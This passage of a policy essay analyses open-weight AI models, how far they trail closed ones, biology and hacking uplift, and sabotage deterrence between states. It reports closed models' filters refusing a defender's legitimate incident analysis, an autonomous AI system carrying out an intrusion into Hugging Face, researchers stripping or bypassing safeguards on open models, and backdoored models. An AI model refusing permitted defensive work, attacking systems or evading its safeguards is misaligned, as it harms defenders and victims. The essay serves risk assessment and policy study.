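The evidence on biology is weaker and more reassuring, with important reservations. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment, a randomised trial. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model parts of the work of making a virus. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

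The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) did so, which is not a significant difference. More participants with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Those with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

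So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their best estimate from pooling the tasks was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large benefit to novices from the models of mid-2025, but a modest benefit remains possible.

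Novices seem to gain more from AI when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The smaller gain in the laboratory fits the work there, since participants had to judge the health of cells by eye and handle samples without contaminating them. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

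The laboratory trial tested closed models, the newest of which came out in August 2025. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. This suggests that the best public models are now more capable than those in the trial, at least in general ability. The trial's result may not hold for better models, more practised users or trained biologists, who can tell good advice from bad.

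### What defenders gain

In July 2026 intruders broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing AI models and datasets. An autonomous AI system carried out the whole attack and obtained some internal datasets and credentials. To work out what had happened, the company had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first sent the data to closed models through commercial services, but their safety filters blocked the requests. The data contained real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

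The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and running the model in-house kept the stolen credentials within the company's systems. Without a public model, a defender would have had to negotiate an exception with a supplier or do more of the work by hand, possibly while the intruder was still active.

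The attack involved models from OpenAI, a closed developer, which revealed this in a post on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure (Fortune, 2026). The incident is therefore good evidence that public weights can help a defender, but no evidence that they helped the attacker. It is also a single case, from a company that depends on open models for its business and has more computing power and expertise than most victims.

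Closed developers can help defenders in other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their best models for security work. A company that registered in advance might avoid the refusals that Hugging Face met, though it might still have to send sensitive data to a supplier. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla's Firefox team also used Mythos Preview. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) credits the team's improvement partly to better models and partly to better methods for directing them, so access alone may not be enough.

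Defenders left out of such programmes can use public models. Z.ai reports that its GLM models have found over 2,400 security flaws, more than 1,000 of them serious. But a flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it. Epoch AI's Firefox result shows that publishing a fix can help attackers before users install it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster. They do not say whether open-weight models favour attack or defence overall.

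The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, expects the systems that stopped one attack to fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos seems right about hospitals in the short run. But a well-staffed company like Hugging Face can put a new model to use within days, so defenders may differ from one another in how fast they adapt as much as they differ from attackers.

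The case for defence is even weaker in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model may not readily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a slightly weaker model. Software companies can release a fix in days, whereas a new treatment usually needs testing and manufacture.

### Attempts to make safeguards last

Developers could give defenders the benefits of a public model while denying attackers some of the dangerous uses if safeguards survived release, but current safeguards do not. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers could remove the safeguards on all 21 open-weight models they tested. Saad Hossain, who led the study, said that current defences do not seem strong enough to guarantee that a public model stays safe once anyone can modify it.

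Attackers may not even need to modify the model. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in its tests. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its comparison deserves some caution, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of open models.

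Researchers are trying to make refusals harder to train away. The Waterloo team built TamperBench, a shared test for comparing defences against the same attacks. Another approach is to leave hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and has no need to refuse. However, users can still supply the missing material themselves. Filtering the data this way also suits biology better than hacking, because much of a hacker's skill is ordinary skill with computers, and a model without that would be of little use to programmers.

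Filters outside the model are easier to build. The French developer Mistral has published Shieldstral, a small model that checks text and images against written rules. A company that offers a public model as a service can use Shieldstral to stop customers from misusing it, but this doesn't stop people who run the weights themselves. Hosts of public models could do more to watch for misuse, since many attackers will rent access rather than buy servers. In Epoch AI's experiments, however, no provider's safeguards interrupted the work.

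A developer can also assume that users will remove a model's safeguards, and test it on that basis before deciding whether to publish the weights. OpenAI assessed how well its gpt-oss models would resist tampering before it released them in August 2025. The larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on one test of practical biological knowledge. Other open-weight models of the time did about as well, so the release changed less than that score alone suggests. OpenAI still concluded that the release could add new biological risks, and it published the weights.

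Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model. That may be enough time to fix a few urgent flaws that the partners find, but the delay can't protect anyone against the model's general ability to find new ones.

Removable safeguards still have some value. In modeling them, Commey assumes that they do nothing to stop sophisticated adversaries but discourage some opportunistic attackers, while inconveniencing legitimate users. This seems fair. A refusal may deter someone acting on impulse, and the table above shows that a release adds most for opportunists. It will not stop an intelligence service, or a criminal who can download a version from which someone else has removed the safeguards.

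### More holders and more saboteurs

When more actors hold a dangerous capability, deterring any one of them removes less of the danger. Pilz and colleagues expect the spread of capabilities to make coordination harder and accidents and misuse more likely. Two great powers might agree to restrain their own projects, each threatening to sabotage the other's if it breaks the agreement. Even if both comply, the agreement might not cover a smaller state or a criminal group that already has the weights.

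How much this matters depends on how the risk is divided among the actors, not only on how many there are. Two cases with invented figures show why. In the first, 40 actors hold a capability and each has a 1 percent chance a year of causing a disaster with it. The combined risk is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33 percent, and a bargain that made two of the actors perfectly safe would reduce it only to about 32 percent. In the second, two great powers each carry a 10 percent risk and the other 38 actors carry 0.1 percent each. A bargain that made the two powers perfectly safe would cut the combined risk from 22 percent to under 4 percent. Hacking with a cheap public model may resemble the first case, with the danger spread widely. Intelligence recursion would probably be closer to the second, because it needs a very capable model and enough chips to run thousands of copies.

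Public models also increase the number of actors who can interfere with an AI project. Covert hacking is low on MAIM's escalation ladder, and a smaller state could now attempt operations that once required a large team of specialists. It would be unlikely to succeed against a frontier developer that defends itself with better models than the public has, but power companies and parts suppliers may be easier targets. A great power that wants a rival's project slowed might see this as helpful, since it raises the chance that somebody's sabotage succeeds.

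The help has a drawback, because a great power can promise only its own restraint. If a dozen other actors might attack a developer's data centre anyway, for ransom or other reasons, the developer gains less by complying with the great power's demands. It will also want to strengthen its defences against all of them. That would make its project harder for the great power to disrupt, which conflicts with MAIM's reliance on rivals' projects staying exposed to each other's attacks.

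More potential saboteurs also make it harder to tell who is responsible for an attack. That may matter little for deterring a project, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but a government deciding whether to retaliate needs to know whom to blame. When Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems, it could not say whether the attacker had used a closed or an open model. The attack was connected to OpenAI's models only when OpenAI admitted the link. If something similar happened to a frontier project during a confrontation between two great powers, the victim might mistake a criminal's intrusion for the other power's first attack.

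## How far open-weight models trail the frontier and how much warning that leaves

By late 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best released closed models by two to seven months on most measures, and by longer on tests whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Once a closed model with a dangerous capability is released, this lag is roughly how long other states have before anyone can download an equivalent. They have more time if they learn of the capability before the model is released, and less if they are slow to recognise it.

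### How researchers calculate a lag

An open model's lag is usually measured as the time between the release of its weights and the earlier date when a closed model first scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to the Intelligence Index, a combination of about ten benchmarks (standardised tests) that the company Artificial Analysis maintains. In June 2026 the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, matched the score that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. In December 2024 DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind.

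The measured lag also depends on the day it is calculated. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, 2026. On December 3 it was still the best open model, but the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model is released, and then drops. Lags measured on release days are therefore shorter than the average over the whole period.

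The lag measured when an open model is released is the shortest delay for any level of ability that the model reaches. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days, according to Raschka, but it also passed Claude Fable 5, which had come out on June 9. Unless another open model reached that level sooner, Fable 5's level of ability took 148 days to become available in an open model, more than twice as long. A state that fears one particular capability should use the delay for that capability, which will often be longer than the published figure.

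All these calculations measure how long open models took to match earlier closed models. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with a score of 368, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nobody yet knows how long an open model will take to reach 368. If the newest closed models can do something unusually hard to copy, the standard measure will not show it until an open model catches up.

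### Estimates of general ability

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the index, since January 2023. In May 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, for the year to date. The increase may mean little, because the earlier figure covers almost three years and the later one only five months.

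The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Benchmark scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed model if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations, so an open model that is probably a little worse can pass. When Epoch AI required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The pace of progress also supports the longer figure. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months.

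Raschka's newer figures use a different Artificial Analysis index, meant for comparing models over several years. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1. Its release did not raise the capability floor on this measure, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already public and scored higher.

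Researchers disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, drew a straight line through the lags on the Intelligence Index, and it reached zero around December 3, 2026. Dborin did not take this result very seriously and repeated the analysis on 18 Artificial Analysis benchmarks, where the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. Raschka's figure for the lag on December 3 was 93 days, so open models had not caught up by then, at least on the newer index.

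Part of the disagreement comes from tuning to public tests. Developers can see the questions in a public benchmark, or at least build close imitations to train on. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open models were four to six months behind closed ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private tests, and that both gaps had grown since early 2025. The analysis measured the time between a closed model passing a set score and an open model passing the same score. Its results therefore include older score levels that a new open model skips past, which makes the lags longer than those measured at release.

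The lags measured on private tests may be somewhat too long. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese models through outside hosts, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. A few "private" tests have also been partly exposed to closed developers. But other evidence also suggests that open models are weaker than benchmarks imply. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on a set of software engineering and research tasks, yet they still preferred Fable for their own daily work. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) suspects that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, but considers it naive to attribute their success to that. It seems fair to conclude that the models are strong, though test scores slightly overstate their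 ability.

### Estimates for hacking

Open models can be much further behind in the capability that worries a rival than their general scores suggest. Hacking is the only dangerous capability for which anyone has published careful estimates of the lag. AISI concluded in July 2026 that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Most of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks, which range from work suited to a data analyst to work that needs over ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier.

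The seven-month end of the range comes from AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in which GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on general ability, 4 on short hacking tasks and almost 7 on long attacks.

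A later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. An earlier version of Epoch AI's hacking index combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model constructs exploits. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the lag as running up to October, about seven weeks after Z.ai had planned to publish the weights. If so, the lag would have been nearer five months at release, and the difference from AISI may be smaller than it looks.

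A single test can be very misleading about the size of the lag. Axios reported that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. On that test alone, the lag would be zero. But GLM-5.3 trailed both models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 was only about three months behind in Raschka's general comparison, but The Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI found it well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking.

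| Estimate | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter definition |
| 17 benchmarks, public tests | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| 17 benchmarks, private tests | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| AISI, hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, general ability | December 2026 | 2 months at release, 3 months by December 3 |

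None of these estimates counts models that closed developers have finished but not released. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also assume that Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Fable. Open models may therefore trail the best existing models by four to seven months more than the table shows. AISI also warns that its July results cannot be used to predict how soon open models will repeat the jumps in hacking ability made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were some of the largest it had seen.

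### How open developers catch up

Most leading open developers stay within a few months of the frontier with far less computing power than their closed rivals. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Training costs fall every year for all developers, so the poorer ones need some advantage that the richer ones lack to stay this close.

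That advantage is probably not better ideas. Testing ideas takes a lot of computing, so the richer laboratories can test more of them, and they also pay researchers better. A shortage of computing pushes a developer to economise, and DeepSeek has invented some notable ways of saving computation, but the richer laboratories can adopt whatever it publishes.

Copying other people's methods helps more. Once a lab has shown that something works, others know it is worth the effort and can often reconstruct the method from hints. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering, and several other developers had their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Researchers also spread methods when they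 gossip or change jobs.

Distillation goes further by copying what a finished model can do. A developer sends a stronger model many questions or tasks, collects its answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This requires only ordinary access to the stronger model, not its weights. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model, which scored 79.8 percent on a competition mathematics test, into several smaller ones. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters (another word for weights) scored 72.6 percent on the same test, while one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent.

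Distillation takes modest amounts of data. Distilling R1 took around 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of distilling from Claude's outputs. Epoch AI guesses in an essay that distillation lets a developer reach similar ability with several times less computing, which would narrow a tenfold gap considerably without closing it. The evidence is thin, as Epoch AI admits, and the savings vary greatly from one test to another.

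Distillation has limits that matter for deterrence. It requires access to the stronger model, so a developer can hinder distillation by keeping its best model private or selling it only to chosen customers. It also copies only what appears in the stronger model's outputs. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than in general. This would make sense if closed models refuse most requests for attacks, leaving few examples to learn from. Developers also still need reinforcement learning alongside distillation, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks with a score.

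Those practice tasks are for sale, and Lambert argues that people who attribute Chinese progress mainly to distillation overlook this market. The leading American laboratories pay very high prices for new sets of tasks, and developers a little behind them buy similar sets later at a steep discount. Lambert expects open models to have more trouble in fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where the data is private, and to stay closest to the frontier in programming, where public code is plentiful and a computer can check the answers. In much of hacking, a program can also often check whether an attack worked.

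Developers can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. In a statement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai attributed every gain to post-training, the refinement that follows the long initial training stage. If post-training alone can produce a dangerous capability, an open-weight developer with a strong base model may need only weeks to add it.

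Cloutier and colleagues think that open models are catching up faster. They divide recent history into eras, each of which begins when a closed laboratory makes a new kind of advance. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model. They took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of the era of AI agents, and six months to match OpenAI's flagship of the time. Cloutier and colleagues say the time halves with each era, which is a strong conclusion to draw from three eras whose starting points they chose. Their claim that the gap widens with each new kind of advance and then narrows is more convincing. A rival government would be most alarmed just after such an advance, when the gap is widest.

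The lag also depends on which developers choose to publish. On December 3, Raschka found that the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind the frontier, compared with 93 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese developers had kept their weights private, the best open-weight model might have been about six months behind instead of three, without any change in what developers knew how to build.

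### From lag to warning time

Suppose that a frontier model first reaches a dangerous capability inside its developer's laboratory. The developer releases it r months later, and an open-weight model matches it L months after that, so the capability becomes public r + L months after it first existed. If a rival state notices d months after the capability first existed, then

warning time = r + L − d.

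The Mythos case gives rough values for these variables. Cloutier and colleagues assumed that r was 114 days, or about 3.7 months. AISI was describing what Mythos Preview could do in April 2026, so d was at most about two months. Taking d as two months, the warning time would be 5.7 months if L = 4 and 8.2 months if L = 6.5. But Anthropic chose to announce the model before releasing Fable. If a developer kept its model secret, a rival would have to find out through spying or an accident, such as the AI intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Commey, OpenAI's own investigation found that the main driver of the intrusion was a research model OpenAI had never released.

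The next table uses invented values for everything except L. The developer keeps its model private for three months, and the rival notices at one of three times.

| When the rival notices | d | Warning time if L = 4 | Warning time if L = 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months before release | 1 | 6 months | 8.5 months |
| On the day of release | 3 | 4 months | 6.5 months |
| Two months after release | 5 | 2 months | 4.5 months |

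If a state learns about a capability only when the model goes on sale, r and d are equal and cancel out, so the warning equals the lag. A developer's private testing then delays when the capability becomes public but gives foreign governments no extra warning. A state gains from r only if it has intelligence about unreleased models. Detecting a capability a month earlier adds as much warning as an extra month of lag, and is easier for a state to arrange.

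The formula treats r and L as independent, which they may not be. A developer that relies on distillation cannot start until the closed model is available, so a longer r delays the open release without changing L. But a developer that is working out the same methods on its own keeps working during that delay, so L shrinks as r grows. If an open developer releases first, L is zero or less, and a rival's only warning is whatever it can learn before the weights appear. A thief who leaked a closed model's weights would have the same effect.

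The average lag is also too optimistic for planning. Warning time ends as soon as any developer releases an adequate open model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only about two months after the closed model it matched. A cautious government might prepare for L = 2 months while expecting a lag nearer to 4 or 6.5.

### The time needed to decide and act

Suppose a government needs two months to confirm what a model can do, one month to agree on a response and two months to carry it out. These figures are also invented, but they show that the government could succeed or fail depending on which reasonable estimate of the lag is correct. If L = 4, five months is too long unless the government noticed before the release. If L = 6.5, the government fails only if it noticed late.

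Governments can move faster than this in a crisis. In 1962, President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba eight days after a spy plane photographed the Soviet missiles. The photographs left little doubt about what was there, but test scores are easier to dispute. In June 2026, the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) found that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. Such confusion delays agreement that a threshold has been crossed, and then agreement on what to do.

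Official testing can also happen only after a model's release, which is a sensible way to measure a public model but gives no warning beforehand. When AISI published its July estimate, for example, it planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis only after Moonshot had released the weights.

By this time a government can no longer prevent the capability from existing, but it can press developers who might publish a model with that capability to hold back, and prepare for the day one of them does not. Pressure is difficult because nobody knows which developer will publish first. Preparation is more certain to be useful, and AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can get ready.

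Commey's model also gives a way to estimate whether such a window is long enough. It calculates the probability that selected defenders finish protecting themselves before adversaries get a substitute and before the public release:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Here τ is the length of the window in years, μ is the rate at which defenders finish, and λ is again the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find a substitute, 0.95 in the baseline. The baseline value of μ is 2.5, so defenders take about five months on average. Defenders have a 9 percent chance of finishing in time with a two-week window, 50 percent with four months, and 61 percent with 6.5 months. Even an unlimited window would give them only a 72 percent chance, because some adversaries will find a substitute before defenders finish, without waiting for a release. The value of μ is an assumption too. If defenders took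 two years on average and adversaries took three months, defenders would have only an 11 percent chance of finishing in time with a one-year window.

The evaluator METR measures frontier progress by time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that frontier models' time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. At that pace, it grows about 2.2 times as long in four months and about 3.5 times as long in 6.5 months. If the best closed model can manage a 27-hour task, a model four months behind would manage about 12.5 hours, and one 6.5 months behind just under 8 hours.

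The same lag in months means a larger difference in ability when progress speeds up. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for AI hacking ability from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. A four-month lag is a 1.4-fold difference at the older rate and a 1.8-fold difference at the newer one. Frontier developers therefore have a bigger lead over the public, but nobody has more time. An 8-hour attack that no public model could carry out in the spring may be routine for one by winter, however far ahead the best closed models are.

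### Notice before the weights appear

Lag estimates can suggest roughly when some developer will publish a capability, but they cannot name the developer or the day. For that, a government has to rely on intelligence or on the developer's own announcement, and announcements rarely come far ahead. Commey compares five releases:

| Model | Time from announcement to full weights |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 264 days |
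| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | Same day |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Same day |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Same day |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 11 days |

GPT-2 is the exception because OpenAI released it in stages during 2019, publishing smaller versions first while it watched for misuse. Commey points out that five hand-picked cases cannot establish what is normal, but Z.ai's plan to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks is much closer to Kimi K3's schedule than to GPT-2's. A developer that copied the GPT-2 schedule today would wait almost nine months, which is longer than most estimates of the lag, so another developer would probably publish something as good first.

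Even a short notice period is useful. Moonshot let customers use Kimi K3 on its own servers from the day of the announcement, so a foreign government could have spent the 11 days testing the model. It could also have warned hospitals and power companies, or called Beijing. But a government starting from nothing could hardly have proved that the model was dangerous, agreed on a demand with its allies and made a credible threat in that time. To influence a release, a government has to settle most of this before it knows which model will be released.

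## Whether deterrence can still restrain the most advanced projects

If AI deterrence still works anywhere once capable weights are public, it should work against the most advanced projects. Their owners are trying to build something much better than anyone can download, so a public model does little to weaken a threat against them. The case for this is fairly strong for now, but it weakens with time. As training gets cheaper, whoever makes the threat has to restrain more developers to keep any given capability out of public hands.

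### Why frontier projects are exposed

A frontier project is slow to replace and, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, relies on costly hardware and conspicuous data centres, often with lax security. They also think powerful states could block its supply of chips for months or years. They argue that a developer could protect itself against all this, but that doing so would take so much time and effort that the developer would fall behind its competitors. Their argument relies heavily on this last point, because it explains why developers would leave their projects exposed.

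The possible targets are few, but they include more than a single leading project. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, counts at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States and several more in allied European countries.

The leading AI developers are also close together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of ability using their scores on 38 benchmarks. The ten best models, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, lay within about 0.2 units of one another. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, so that gap represents between four and five months of progress. A state that sabotaged only the leading developer would therefore gain a few months before a competitor reached the same point. To stop a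 rival country's bid, it would have to threaten all of that country's leading laboratories, or the government that can restrain them.

### Finding, disabling and replacing a project

Critics of MAIM doubt that a rival could find out in time that a project had become dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, suggest a developer might hide its data centres or spread training over many sites. Even if the developer hid nothing, rivals might misjudge what its model could do. David Abecassis, in MIRI's essay on MAIM, adds that developers themselves have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws.

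Arnold objects that spies might watch the wrong things. Chips and data centres are visible, but new algorithms or better use of data can matter as much. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 surprised senior officials of both the outgoing and incoming American administrations. The United States might also see China stockpiling chips and prepare to attack, when China was only planning a national cloud computing service.

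Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. They argue that rivals would spy on each other and prepare cyberattacks even without MAIM. They want states to agree on ways to improve visibility, such as verifying where chips are and letting AI systems help inspect data centres. Arnold had objected that such tools did not exist yet. Hendrycks and Khoja call the early work on them promising but don't say the tools are ready. Their reply shows that MAIM doesn't create the visibility problem, but it leaves most of it unsolved.

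Open-weight release gives some help to those monitoring AI projects. Arnold notes that China's leading companies increasingly publish their models, which makes their progress easier to follow, though only after each release.

Disabling a project raises other difficulties. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, criticised the proposal soon after it appeared. Mazarr later restated their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis doubts that hacking would do much better. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips come in several designs and belong to different operators, and a victim that noticed an attack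 could turn off the power before the damage spread. In the war games Abecassis describes, each side's sabotage slowed the other's AI work but never halted it.

These objections are strongest against an attempt to end a country's AI effort. Spoiling a single training run is much easier. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney observes that computing is currently very centralised and fairly easy to sabotage. He adds that an attacker might hide malicious code in a model, or merely claim to have done so. The owner might then be unable to trust the model for military work, even with its data centres intact. This would help a rival that feared the model's military use, but it would do little to reduce the danger of an AI escaping its developer's control.

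Even a successful attack may only cause delay, since the victim can restart from an earlier copy, rebuild its data centres or, as Wildeford and Delaney point out, move training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't have to prevent superintelligence to be useful. They hope to delay destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. On that view, a delay is useful provided that such an arrangement follows.

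Delaney estimates a chance of about 25 percent that Chinese threats or attacks would slow American AI development by at least six months. He multiplies three rough guesses: 70 percent that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, 60 percent that it would then attack, and 60 percent that the United States would back down. Because the guesses are his own, the calculation is more useful for showing how many conditions deterrence depends on than for estimating the exact odds.

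Governments can also change how exposed their projects are. A reply printed below Wildeford and Delaney's essay argues that states should preserve their mutual vulnerability even if AI comes to need less centralised computing, perhaps by agreeing to keep their chips concentrated. Mazarr, by contrast, wants the United States to conceal, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody can hope to gain from a first strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making the industry more resilient. If governments take this advice, frontier projects will become harder to threaten whether or not developers release capable open-weight models.

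### Why control of a threshold is temporary

Suppose that sabotage threats work well today, and that a government wants to keep one capability out of public hands, such as the ability to break into a power grid without human help. At first, only a few developers could train a model that can do this. Threatening to sabotage their projects keeps the capability from the public as long as it lies above the capability floor, meaning that no published model has it. Once anyone publishes a model that does, sabotaging a project that aims for the capability no longer keeps it out of public hands.

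To keep a capability private permanently, the government has to restrain everyone who can reach it and might publish it, because a single release makes it public. Suppose the threats are fairly effective, and each developer able to reach the capability has only a 10 percent chance of publishing it in a given year. With three such developers, the capability has a 73 percent chance of staying private for a year. With ten the chance is 35 percent, and with 30 it is 4 percent. The chance also falls over time, and with three developers it is only 21 percent over five years. The 10 percent is invented, and real developers watch one another instead of deciding independently, but the chance of staying private would still fall with more developers and more time.

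The number of capable developers grows because training gets cheaper. Part of this comes from cheaper chips and part from algorithmic efficiency, which means reaching the same ability with fewer arithmetic operations. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A capability that takes C operations to train today would then take

C / 6^t

operations t years from now. The table applies this to a capability that needs 10^26 operations. It assumes a training run of 100 days on Nvidia H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The prices follow Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, who put the cost of 16 such chips at about $500,000 in 2025.

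| | Operations needed | Chips for a 100-day run | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 29,000 | $900 million |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 | $150 million |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | $25 million |

The first project is a conspicuous target that few organisations can afford. Two years later, many companies and most governments could afford one. An installation of 800 chips would draw roughly a megawatt of power, which is ordinary for a commercial data centre. It would also be smaller than the one DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1, a model it gave away, judging by Scher and colleagues' estimate that the model took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

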